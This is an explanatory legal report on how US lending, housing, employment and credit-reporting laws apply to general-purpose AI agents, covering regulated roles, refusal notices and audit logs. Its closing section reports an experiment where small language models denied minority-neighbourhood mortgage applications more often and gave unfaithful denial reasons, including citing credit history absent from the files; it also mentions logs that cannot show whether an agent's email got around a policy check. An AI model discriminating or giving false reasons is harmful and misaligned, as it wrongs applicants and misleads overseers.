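# Which laws apply when one AI agent works across lending, housing, employment and credit reporting

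## What a general-purpose agent is and how US sector laws work

US laws on lending, housing, employment and credit reporting developed separately. Congress passed the main federal statutes between 1964 and 1990, and each has its own enforcers and its own definition of who must comply. A general-purpose AI agent plans and carries out many kinds of task through software tools and isn't built for any one of them, so it can work in several of these fields. The same agent can look for an apartment, draw up a list of job candidates and fetch mortgage rates in one afternoon. Which rules apply depends on what the agent does at each step and for whom.

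### From a scoring model to an agent

A credit-scoring model is an example of the older kind of tool. A lender, or a company that sells to lenders, collects records of how much past borrowers owed, how often they paid late, and whether they repaid. A training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions match those known outcomes. The finished model takes a new applicant's debts and payment history and returns only a number. A lender that wants to predict something else will usually build another model.

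Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) call tools like this task-specific in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, a paper for the March 2026 Symposium on Computer Science and Law (CSLAW). A general-purpose model is trained differently. Its builders train it to predict missing words in enormous amounts of text, and in the process it forms an internal representation of language that is also useful for tasks it wasn't trained on. Other companies can then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Wang and colleagues still count a model as general-purpose after someone has fine-tuned it to make one kind of prediction, because the company that built the base model may not know about the fine-tuning.

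A general-purpose agent is a general-purpose AI model that uses tools in a loop. Given a user's instruction, the model drafts a plan, calls a tool (such as a web browser or another company's plug-in), reads the result and picks the next step. It repeats this until the job is finished or a person has to approve something. The instruction determines whether the agent is working in housing, credit or another field, because nothing in the loop itself is specific to any of them.

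One current example of a general-purpose agent is ChatGPT Work, introduced in July, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describes as an agent for longer tasks that runs across a user's connected apps and files. Since 25 August it can also work on some websites that require a login, once the user has signed in. OpenAI's suggested uses include choosing and signing up for utilities at a new apartment, and finding profiles of people who fit a job description and are open to work. The agent asks for confirmation before "consequential actions", and OpenAI's examples are completing a reservation or a payment. Compiling a shortlist of candidates involves neither, though it may matter a good deal to people left off the list.

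Plug-ins from other companies add housing, credit and job-search functions to ChatGPT. CoStar Group's *OPENAI FEATURES APARTMENTS.COM IN GPT-6 ASTRA APARTMENT-HUNTING DEMO* (2026), a press release from the owner of Apartments.com, describes renters who compare units, message a property manager and book a tour without leaving ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *LendingTree Connects ChatGPT Conversations to Its Financial Services Marketplace* (2026) reports that users can enter an estimated credit score, a state and a loan amount to see how these affect mortgage rates, then go to LendingTree's site for personal offers. Job seekers can connect an account with the job board Indeed, which shares their name, general location, work history, education and skills with ChatGPT so that it can match them with openings, though they still apply on Indeed's site. ZipRecruiter has since launched a similar app, according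 to HR Dive.

The partner companies have mostly kept the application itself, which is the regulated step, on their own pages. But the assistant can also suggest lenders without a partner. National Mortgage Professional's *ChatGPT Introduces Zillow Search Functionality* (2025) reports that when reporters asked ChatGPT for a local mortgage broker in October 2025, it named several lenders without using a plug-in. One suggestion was a loan officer whom the reporters could not find in the national licensing register. This was a single informal test of a version now more than a year old, but it shows how easily an assistant can go from answering a question to referring someone to a lender.

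### Four bodies of law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits creditors from discriminating against an applicant, in any aspect of a credit transaction, because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because the applicant's income comes from public assistance. Creditors include people who regularly lend and people who regularly arrange for others to lend. Refusing credit or offering worse terms usually counts as an adverse action, and the creditor must notify the applicant of it.

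The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental, advertising and financing of homes. It prohibits discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin or familial status, which chiefly means having children under 18 in the household. Of the four laws, it is the least specific about who must comply. Some provisions apply to a type of business, such as mortgage lending, but many apply to anyone who does what they prohibit, with exemptions for certain small owners.

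The main employment discrimination statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (race, colour, religion, sex and national origin), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (workers aged 40 and over) and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. They cover hiring, firing, pay and other terms of work. They generally apply to employers with at least 15 employees, or 20 for the age statute. They also apply to labour unions and employment agencies, meaning those who regularly find workers for employers or jobs for workers.

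The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 deals mainly with information and has little to do with discrimination. A consumer report is information about a person supplied for deciding on credit, employment, housing or similar matters. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply reports to third parties. The agency must follow reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate and may supply them only for purposes the Act permits. A lender, landlord or employer who relies on a report to turn someone down must tell that person so.

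These duties apply to particular kinds of people and organisations when they do particular things, whatever tool they use. A landlord who turns away families with children breaks the Fair Housing Act whether they use a letter, a spreadsheet or an AI agent. Using AI therefore creates no exemption. The agent itself cannot be the regulated party, meaning the person or company on whom a statute places its duties, because the statutes define "person" by listing human beings and organisations, and software is not on the lists. A company that builds an AI model has no duties under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if it does not lend money, arrange loans or take part in credit decisions.

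Discrimination in lending, housing and employment has two legal forms. Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A recruiter who leaves out anyone over fifty commits it, whether by hand or by instructing an agent to do it. Disparate impact is a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification, even if there is no discriminatory motive. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants by how unbroken their work history is would probably push down women who took time out to raise children. Under Title VII, the employer would then have to show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity.

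Whether the law allows disparate impact claims depends on the statute. The Supreme Court recognised them under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress added them to the statute in 1991. The Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, by five votes to four, but has never decided whether they are allowed in credit cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The order changes who is likely to bring a claim, but it does not change the statutes.

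### The people around the agent

Three roles recur when businesses or consumers use agents. The developer builds the model or agent and makes it available to others. The deployer is a business that uses the agent in its own operations, such as a property manager who has it sort rental applications. The user is the individual who gives the instructions. When a renter uses an agent to look for an apartment, the renter is the user and there may be no deployer. The companies that provide plug-ins don't fit neatly into any of the three roles. These labels help keep track of who did what, but they have no legal effect under the four bodies of law just described, which apply based on whether a company is a creditor, an employer, an employment agency and so on.

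In agency law, an agent is a person or firm that acts on behalf of another, called the principal, and under the principal's control. A leasing company that shows apartments for a landlord is the landlord's agent, and the landlord is often liable for what the company does. Both agent and principal must be legal persons, a category that includes firms. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's standard summary of the common law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) reports on a Wallet feature through which ChatGPT's agents can make purchases for the user, but this does not make the software a legal agent. Job applicants have asked the courts whether a company that supplies such software can be one.

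### Why the model is a poor target

A legislature could try to avoid this sorting of roles by regulating the model itself, but Wang and colleagues argue that this tends to work badly for general-purpose AI. They distinguish a regulatory target, the thing a rule governs, from a regulatory objective, the outcome the rule is meant to bring about. For task-specific tools, the two match. Hiring, credit and tenant scores all help someone make a decision about a person, and they raise much the same concerns about fairness, explanation and accountability, so one set of safeguards can cover all three. Colorado's legislature attempted something like this in 2024 for systems it classed as high-risk.

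A general-purpose model can rank tenants too, but it can also write children's stories and draft legal documents. The risk in the stories is unsuitable material, while the risk in the legal documents is invented facts or leaked client secrets. Wang and colleagues see no single objective that covers all these uses. The uses share technical features, namely the model's size and the amount of computing used to train it. These are easy to measure but are poor guides to whether an applicant for an apartment will be treated fairly. Rules based on them are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

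Generality also makes testing harder. To check a tenant-screening model, an evaluator can hold back past cases with known outcomes, run the model on them and compare the results across groups. Wang and colleagues point out that such a test has an obvious target and clear limits, and that others can repeat it. A general-purpose model lacks these advantages because nobody can list everything that users will ask of it, and a change in the prompt can change its behaviour on what looks like the same task.

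This matters for disparate impact, which the paper uses loosely to mean any difference in how a system benefits or burdens groups. In court, showing such a difference is only the first step, and the question of justification comes next. Asking about ChatGPT's impact on Black renters in general would be nearly meaningless, but a property manager can measure how its own instructions to ChatGPT affected its own applicants. Testing is therefore a real problem for developers but a much smaller one for deployers, who at least know what decision they are making.

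One of the remaining two differences matters less here than the other. General-purpose AI raises legal questions that scoring models seldom raised, including copyright in generated text, defamation and help with biological weapons, each with its own doctrine and experts. These questions are a good reason to doubt that one AI statute could serve every purpose, but they have little to do with who gets a loan.

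Liability depends heavily on how companies divide up the work. The developer of a scoring model usually knows its final use and often works alongside the customer. By contrast, a general-purpose model passes from its developer to firms that adapt it, and then to firms that build it into products. Courts generally limit liability to harms that a defendant could foresee, which is one reason telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Under product liability law, a supplier of parts is liable if a part is defective or if the supplier substantially helps fit it into the finished product. Wang and colleagues think this rule works poorly for fine-tuned models, because nobody can separate the original model from the changes to see which one caused the harm.

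The foreseeability argument looks weaker for the agents of 2026 than for a bare model. A developer that suggests using its agent to find job candidates, as OpenAI does, can hardly call recruitment an unforeseeable use. Wang and colleagues' partial answer is that a particular outcome may be unpredictable even when the general field is known. They also think developers should not escape responsibility, because there are few developers and they keep a lot of control over their systems.

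Their diagnosis favours older kinds of statute, and they recommend rules about uses and consequences. The four bodies of law avoid the problem of a poorly fitting target because they were never written to regulate the technology itself. The divided supply chain is still a problem for them, since each applies only to people in defined roles. When a renter uses one company's assistant to search a second company's listings and write to a third company's manager, several people may fit a given role, or nobody may.

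### The order of work

Finding the applicable law therefore starts with the session rather than the model. The first step is to split the session into separate acts, since a single conversation may contain a housing search, a loan referral and a background check, and no one statute covers all three. The next is to compare each act with the sector law for that activity, such as arranging credit, advertising a home, procuring workers or assembling a report. Only then does it make sense to ask whether the developer, deployer, user or some other company legally performed the act, because the answer can differ from one act to the next. State and foreign laws that span several sectors add their own lists of decisions and duties. The last step is to find the regulator with authority over that party for that act, though sometimes there isn't one.

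## Dividing an agent's work into separately regulated acts

The first step starts from the agent's log, the running record of what the user asked, which tools the agent called, what came back and what the agent did next. An afternoon's log can run to hundreds of entries, and most have no legal interest. Nobody's position changes when an agent scrolls down a page or retries a failed search. The task is to group the entries into acts, where an act is a stretch of work that ends in one result with possible legal consequences for somebody. Eight kinds cover most of what an agent does in the four fields:

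- Informing: answering a question, such as how large a deposit landlords in Denver usually want.
- Referring: sending a person, or that person's details, to a particular lender, landlord or employer.
- Collecting facts: looking up information about a named person.
- Compiling a file: putting those facts together in a record that someone can use or pass on.
- Scoring or ranking: giving people a number or putting them in order.
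- Deciding: accepting or refusing someone, or setting the terms.
- Announcing the decision: telling the person the outcome.
- Signing or paying: committing someone to a lease, a loan or a purchase.

Some acts are hard to classify. An agent goes from informing to referring once it names a particular company, as ChatGPT did when reporters asked it for a mortgage broker. Its ranking becomes a decision when nobody looks below the top of the list. For example, a recruiter who receives 300 applications and opens only the ten that the agent ranked first has in practice let the agent reject the other 290 applicants. When an act could fit two categories, it is safer to record both and test the act under each.

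### Four questions for each act

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the rules that apply to an agent depend on the domain it works in, the external actions it takes, and the people whose rights those actions affect. They wrote for companies that sell agents in Europe, but the test also works in the United States because it doesn't depend on European definitions. It leaves out the agent's internal design because most agents share the same one.

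Their table applies the test to nine categories of agent: customer service, recruitment, coding, finance, sales, research, IT operations, healthcare and personal assistance. Each row lists what the agent does, which outside systems it connects to and which laws apply. A recruitment agent, for example, screens and ranks CVs, books interviews and drafts rejections, using the employer's applicant database, calendar and email. This work puts it in the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, which carries extensive duties. An agent that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties under the Act, even though the two may run on identical software.

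The table's rows suit a general-purpose agent less well, because it can move from the personal assistance row to the recruitment row within an hour. The conditions inside some of the rows are more useful, because they depend on what the agent does. A customer service agent becomes high-risk if a company builds it into credit or insurance decisions, and a finance agent does if it assesses whether people are creditworthy. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's first task is to inventory the agent's external actions, data, connected systems and affected people. They suggest asking questions about each tool, such as whether it handles personal data or operates in a regulated sector. For US sector law, these questions work better when asked about each act rather than each tool, since an agent can use the same email tool to invite one applicant to a viewing and refuse another.

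The domain of an agent's act depends on what the affected person is trying to get. A web search on a woman's name is a housing matter if she has applied for an apartment and an employment matter if she has applied for a job. Credit reporting law can apply in either case, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act's coverage depends on the purpose for which someone supplies information.

An act's external effect is whatever is different outside the session once the act is over, such as a new file that other people can open, a message in someone's inbox, a refusal or a debt. Often nothing has changed, and the act can usually be left until last.

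An agent's actions often put at stake the rights of someone other than its user. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. In lending, housing, employment and credit reporting, the affected person is usually an applicant, who gave the agent no instructions and may not know it exists.

Under US sector law, it also matters whether an agent works for the person making a decision or the person affected by it, which the three variables leave out. A lender's agent that ranks borrowers and a borrower's agent that ranks lenders both do ranking in the lending domain. But the lender's agent can cause someone to be refused a loan because of race or age, while the borrower's agent helps someone shop around. The landlord, employer or lender usually owes the duties, and the applicant usually holds the rights.

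An act is not exempt from the law just because the agent does it for the applicant. Title VII also covers employment agencies that work for job seekers, and an assistant that leaves certain neighbourhoods out of its own user's apartment search may harm that user. It can also be unclear whom the agent is working for. Useful evidence is who gave the instruction, who receives the result and who pays. If this evidence points to different people, as when a renter asks for a loan and the lender pays for the introduction, the analysis should record the conflict.

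### One prompt, several statutes

Suppose the owner of a hotel company with forty employees and a dozen rental apartments gives an AI agent a single request: look online for information about nine applicants for night manager, pick the best, reject the rest, offer that person an apartment, and put them in touch with a lender for the deposit. The agent's log of this work divides into seven acts.

| Act | Domain | External effect | Whose rights | Law to check first |
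|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web for nine names | Employment | Little so far | Nine applicants | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| Compile nine files | Employment | A record that the owner can reuse or pass on | Nine applicants | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| Rank the nine | Employment | An order that the owner will probably follow | Nine applicants | Employment discrimination statutes |
| Choose one | Employment | Eight people lose the job | Nine applicants | Employment discrimination statutes |
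| Email the refusals | Employment | Eight people learn the outcome | Eight applicants | Fair Credit Reporting Act, for any notice due |
| Offer an apartment | Housing | One home goes to the winner | The winner and other would-be renters | Fair Housing Act |
| Send the winner's details to a lender | Credit | A loan application may begin | The winner | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |

The last column lists candidates, and each still needs to be checked against the statute's definitions. The agent works for the owner in the first six rows. In the seventh, it may work for the owner, the winner or the lender, depending on who asked for the loan and who benefits from it.

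Splitting a run in this way can hide how earlier acts affected later ones. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, treats a sequence of actions as the unit of harm, because what an agent retrieved earlier can explain what it did later. A web search on nine names looks harmless alone, but it matters a great deal if it turned up a photograph of one person and the agent then ranked that person last. The list of acts should therefore stay in order, with a note of which earlier acts fed into each later one.

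Nannini and colleagues propose a four-level hierarchy in which a domain contains business processes, a process contains types of decision, and each type contains individual actions. An individual action inherits the labels of its type unless something about it differs, so nobody needs to analyse every applicant from scratch. A landlord who screens hundreds of people can label the "tenant score" type once, then look separately at the few for whom the agent ran an extra search or changed the criteria halfway through.

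### One act, two statutes

A single act can also fall under more than one statute, and tenant scoring is the clearest example. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Fair Credit Reporting Act, tells landlords that background reports from screening companies are consumer reports. In a leaflet for renters, the Justice Department (2024) explains that landlords must also send an adverse action notice for decisions based on a screening company's score or recommendation, including higher rent, a larger deposit or a demand for a co-signer. If the same score has a disparate impact, the Fair Housing Act also applies. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) argues that screening reports do have a disparate impact on Black and Latino renters. It reports that almost two-thirds of the landlords in one survey had received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation.

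*CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), decided in February by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, involved claims under both statutes arising from a single report. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, to move in with her in Connecticut. The building's manager, WinnResidential, screened him with a CoreLogic product, which found a criminal record. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which the authorities there later withdrew. WinnResidential refused him. Arroyo sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act over the effect of criminal record screening on Hispanic applicants, and under the Fair Credit Reporting Act over its failure to give her Mikhail's file.

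On the housing claim, the Second Circuit asked what CoreLogic had done and whether it had caused the refusal. It thought the trial court was wrong to start with whether the Act covered a company like CoreLogic, because the Act excludes no class of defendant. The screening had several parts. WinnResidential chose which offences counted and how far back to look, CoreLogic filtered its records to match, and WinnResidential decided what to do with the result. WinnResidential had also set the product to hide the details from on-site staff, so the manager who told Arroyo about the refusal could not see the reason for it. The claim failed because CoreLogic's part was too remote from the refusal.

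The credit reporting claim failed because Arroyo had not proved her authority to see her son's file. She was his court-appointed conservator, but the copy of the certificate she sent to CoreLogic did not show the court's seal. Race and who made the decision played no part in that failure. An AI assistant that requests a file for its user would presumably face a similar demand for proof. The two claims concerned the same report but depended on separate facts, and someone who had checked only one statute would have missed one of them.

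The source of a score can also affect which statutes apply. If a landlord's own agent calculates a score from the application form alone, the question of disparate impact remains, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act may not apply because no outside business has supplied a report.

### Common errors

US sector law does not require deciding what kind of product an agent is before working out which laws apply, and that decision is hard to make. European companies have tried a similar classification using the AI Act's risk categories. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. The paper also gives the example of a legal agent that analyses leases, whose function may change once there is a lawsuit. A general-purpose agent is even harder to classify, for the reasons that Wang and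 colleagues give.

Another mistake is to rely on a disclaimer. Filiquarian Publishing sold 99-cent phone apps for searching criminal records, and stated in its terms that the apps were not for employment screening and did not comply with the Fair Credit Reporting Act. According to the FTC, the company advertised one app to people who were hiring and wanted a quick check. The company settled in 2013, and the FTC took the case to show that a disclaimer does not exempt a business that meets the definition of a consumer reporting agency.

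Spokeo, a people-search website, added a similar statement to its terms in 2010. Its site had a tab for recruiters, and it took no action over customers who had already registered, according to IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals. The FTC alleged that Spokeo was operating as a consumer reporting agency. Spokeo also settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's argument in either case. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar view of European law, that a general statement that an agent is not for high-risk use is not enough if customers can easily use it that way.

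Disclaimers can still help a company's defence. CoreLogic's report told the landlord to verify the record and apply its own policies, and the Second Circuit counted this in CoreLogic's favour. Unlike Filiquarian's warning, CoreLogic's disclaimer matched how customers used the product. A disclaimer is best treated as a factual claim and checked against the log.

That check fails if the log leaves out too much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an action that a log covers from one that an auditor can recover. If the log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the answer, it covers the action, but nobody can tell what the agent learned. In another example, a log shows that an agent sent an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version or that a person approved the rewritten one. Without those entries, an auditor can't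 tell an ordinary message from one sent to get around the policy.

Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that the log never records, nobody can determine compliance from the log, however many events it contains. In tenant screening, the missing field could be the source of a fact. For example, an agent might compile a web file on an applicant and then give a low score, but the log might not show whether the agent consulted the file when scoring. The landlord then cannot establish whether the file contributed to the refusal, and so cannot be sure what notice the applicant should get.

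*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers make it possible to record an agent's inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including how retrieved information influenced a decision. A log kept to comply with sector law also needs to record the name of the affected person, the criteria in force at the time, the company that supplied each fact, and who approved the result.

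Public documentation suggests that the later parts of this chain are the weakest. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers and technical or governance documents, mostly about agents. Tool use was clearly visible in 40 and monitoring records in 37, but only six clearly showed where someone could stop an action, and only one clearly showed how an affected person could challenge it. These counts cover only published material, and organisations' private controls may be better. Delay is a weak reason to go without controls, since Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before they run and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

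Privacy is a better reason for caution, because a complete log of a screening run contains personal information about everyone who applied. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each audience its own view of the log, with the views linked by a common identifier for the action. An auditor might see the whole record, while a rejected applicant would see the act that concerned them, the organisation responsible and how to seek a correction.

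### The property manager's week

A property management company gives one general-purpose agent a week's work. The agent screens 200 apartment applicants, and the company accepts 50 and rejects 150. The agent then refers all 50 accepted applicants to a deposit lender, which lends tenants money for their security deposits, and the company earns a fee for the referrals. The lender declines 10 of the 50.

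In the same week, 120 other people apply for jobs, and the agent shortlists 36, leaving out 84. It also searches the web and compiles a file on each of the 320 rental and job applicants.

The agent's work that week therefore includes at least four kinds of act in three domains. The company decides who gets an apartment or an interview, while the lender decides who gets a loan. The lender turns down 10 people whom the company has approved for an apartment, leaving them without a loan to cover the deposit.

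## Lending: when an agent makes someone a creditor, a broker or a service provider

The property manager whose agent sends accepted tenants to a deposit lender does not lend money, but may still be a creditor for part of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act because of how Regulation B defines the word. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal agency for consumer finance, writes Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under the Act. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, part of the bureau's official commentary, defines credit as any right to defer payment of a debt, regardless of the number of instalments or whether the lender charges for it. A loan for a security deposit therefore counts as credit.

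### Deciders and referrers

Section 1002.2(l) of Regulation B covers two groups of creditors. The first group, deciders, are people and companies that regularly take part in credit decisions, including decisions about the terms, in the ordinary course of business. Banks are deciders, and an investor can be one too if it influences a loan decision by telling the lender whether it would buy the loan. Deciders owe every duty in Regulation B. They must not discriminate, must notify people they refuse, must keep records, and face limits on the personal questions they may ask.

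Referrers regularly send applicants or prospective applicants to creditors, or choose creditors for them. The CFPB's examples are real estate brokers, car dealers, home builders and home-improvement contractors. Referrers owe only two duties. Section 1002.4(a) prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, and section 1002.4(b) prohibits statements that discourage people from applying because of a trait such as race, sex or age. Referrers don't have to send refusal notices.

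The Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, in eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, has the same definition. It also says that people who deal with a lender aren't creditors for the lender's violation unless they knew, or had reasonable notice, of the practice behind it before they got involved in the transaction. The property manager therefore isn't automatically liable for the deposit lender's bias, but that could change for later referrals once rejected tenants complain about it.

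### Recommending lenders for a fee

A company might run a general-purpose assistant that suggests lenders, and the lenders might pay the company for each introduction. When the assistant names particular lenders, the company chooses creditors for the user, as referrers do.

A company meets the definition only if it refers people regularly and in the ordinary course of business. It doesn't have to charge a fee, but a fee for each introduction makes those conditions hard to deny. A developer that earns no fee but whose assistant names a lender in a small share of millions of conversations does so regularly, though it could argue that choosing lenders isn't its business. Neither the definition nor the bureau's commentary settles whether such a developer is covered.

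As a referrer, the company could not legally have its assistant send Black users to more expensive lenders or hide some lenders from women. If a lender turned down someone the assistant had referred, only the lender would owe that person a notice.

The company comes closer to making credit decisions when its assistant applies the lender's criteria. If the assistant asks for users' income and debts and forwards only the users who meet a threshold, the company seems to be taking part in a credit decision, especially if the lender chose the threshold and never sees the people the assistant filters out. The CFPB's commentary doesn't discuss such filters, and a company that operates one would be unwise to assume that it is only a referrer.

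A lender's own assistant can turn a casual question into an application. Under the CFPB's commentary, whether an inquiry becomes an application depends on how the lender responds, not on what the customer asks. If a customer gives her income and planned down payment, and a loan officer explains the lender's general policies, she has only made an inquiry. If the lender evaluates her information, decides to decline and tells her so, it has refused an application and must send a notice. Loan officers can learn to explain only general policies, but a chat assistant asked "would I qualify?" may evaluate the customer's information and answer no, which would require a notice.

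The lender can't avoid this by stating that it accepts only written forms. The bureau looks at what lenders do as well as their stated procedures, so a lender that makes decisions on oral requests is accepting oral applications.

### Licences, referral fees and service providers

Mortgage intermediaries face further rules. Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, defines a loan originator as a person or company that, for pay, takes mortgage applications, arranges or negotiates mortgages, or helps consumers obtain them. An originator's pay may not depend on the loan's terms, so a company that fell within this definition could not earn more when its assistant found the user a loan with a higher interest rate. An originator also may not steer a borrower towards a loan because that loan pays the originator more, unless the loan is in the borrower's interest.

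The SAFE Act of 2008 requires individuals who take mortgage applications and offer or negotiate terms for pay to hold a state licence or a federal registration. Only a human can hold one, so an agent that negotiates a mortgage rate for a lender does work the law reserves for licensed or registered people. States also license mortgage brokerage companies, and some define these to include companies that only introduce borrowers to lenders for a fee. Some also license brokers of other consumer loans.

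With mortgages, the referral fee itself may be illegal. The Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974 prohibits paying or accepting a fee for referring someone to a mortgage lender, but allows payment for goods or services that the recipient actually provides. An assistant's owner therefore takes less legal risk by selling lenders advertising at a flat price than by charging them for each borrower. These rules don't affect the property manager's fee, because the deposit loan is not a mortgage.

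The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 can also cover a company that isn't a creditor. The Act prohibits unfair, deceptive or abusive practices by companies that offer consumer financial products, including those that broker loans, and by their service providers. A service provider supplies a material service to such a company in connection with the product, for example by helping to design or operate it. The Act excludes companies that only supply a support service of a kind that businesses in general buy, or that only sell time or space for advertisements. A developer can probably rely on the first exclusion if it sells the same model to many kinds of business, but probably not if it builds a loan assistant for a bank.

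The advertising exclusion is harder to apply to an assistant that chooses which users see a lender's offer. In 2022 the CFPB issued an interpretive rule that limited this exclusion for digital marketers. The bureau withdrew that rule on 12 May 2025, along with a 2024 circular on digital intermediaries that steer consumers towards particular financial products (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The Act has not changed, but companies now have less guidance on how the bureau reads it.

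### The notice after a refusal

An adverse action in lending is usually a refusal to lend roughly the amount, or on roughly the terms, that the applicant requested. A refusal doesn't count if the lender makes a counteroffer and the applicant accepts it. The lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* lists what a refusal notice must contain. The notice must be in writing, state the action, identify the creditor and its federal regulator, and summarise the ban on discrimination. It must also either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them, and the lender must reply within 30 days of a request.

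Lenders don't have to send these notices for "incidental credit", which is consumer credit with no finance charge that does not involve a credit card and is payable in at most four instalments. A tenant refused an interest-free deposit loan payable over three months might therefore receive no notice under Regulation B, although the lender still could not discriminate.

If an agent sends one application to several lenders and the applicant accepts credit from one of them, the others don't have to send a notice. If nobody offers credit, or the applicant doesn't accept what is offered, each lender that refused must notify the applicant. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* allows one lender, or a third party that isn't a creditor, to send a single notice for all of them. The notice must name every lender and match any reasons it gives to the right lender. The company behind the agent could send this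 notice. A lender isn't liable for the company's mistakes if it supplied accurate information on time and has reasonable procedures to prevent violations.

The reasons are the hardest part when a language model has shaped the decision. They must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant, and the bureau thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

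With a conventional scoring model, the lender can work out the reasons for a denial. One method the CFPB accepts compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Say an applicant gets 12 points for payment history and 30 for existing debts, and that group averages 25 and 32. The shortfalls are 13 and 2, so payment history is the main reason.

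A language model that reads a loan file as text has no such list of points. The lender can ask it for its reasons, but the answer is also generated text and may sound sensible without describing what led to the refusal. The lender can also change one fact in the file and run the model again to see whether the decision changes. That is better evidence, though a long file contains many facts and they may affect the decision only in combination.

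Regulation B has no obvious category for a credit decision that relies on an AI agent. A credit scoring system qualifies as statistically sound only if its builders derived it from data on past applicants and validated it statistically. Every other method is "judgmental", and under the official commentary the reasons given for an adverse decision must come from the factors in the applicant's record that the person making the decision actually reviewed. If a loan officer reads only the agent's summary, it is unclear which factors they reviewed. If no officer was involved, that part of the commentary is hard to apply.

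The CFPB addressed AI refusals in two circulars, in 2022 and 2023. Under the 2022 circular, as the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it, a lender can't excuse a failure to comply by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that the bureau withdrew 67 documents together because it now prefers not to issue guidance, and that it did not dispute what any of them said. The duty to give accurate reasons still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the circulars.

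Liput (2026), in the trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau issued a new Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. Its number and contents are so close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that Liput may have confused the two, so lenders should check with the bureau before citing the new one. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the advocacy group Better Markets criticised the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, in November, saying its AI framework ignores the risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons.

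### Language models as mortgage underwriters

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), an experiment published the same month, shows how unreliable a model's stated reasons can be. It used applications that lenders had refused in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas, taken from the 2023 records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. All were from neighbourhoods with a Black or Hispanic majority, or with at least 30 percent Asian residents.

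They then made a second version of each application, replacing the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area whose relative income was within 10 percent of the original. Everything else, including the applicant's income, loan amount, debts and loan-to-value ratio, stayed the same. This gave 8,373 pairs. Four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, had to approve or deny each version and choose reasons for any denial from nine standard codes. Each model judged every application under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 decisions.

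When given no instruction about bias, three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version of the application significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 percent of the original applications but 34.0 percent of the same applications when the white neighbourhood's figures were substituted. Llama-3.1-8B's average gap was 12 percentage points.

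Mistral-7B's average gap was only 0.6 points, so a check of approval rates would have found almost nothing, but the reasons it gave for denials differed. Among the New York pairs in which it denied both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3 percent of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7 percent of the white-neighbourhood ones. "Other" gives an applicant nothing to fix or dispute, and it seems unlikely to count as a specific reason under Regulation B. The fourth model, a version of Llama fine-tuned for finance, cited credit history more often for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia. The applications contained no credit history, so a lender that copied this reason into a notice would be giving a false one.

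Instructions against bias had mixed results. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12 points to 5.6, but telling it that it was a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Qwen2.5-7B's gap grew from 4.1 points to 6.8 when it was instructed to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

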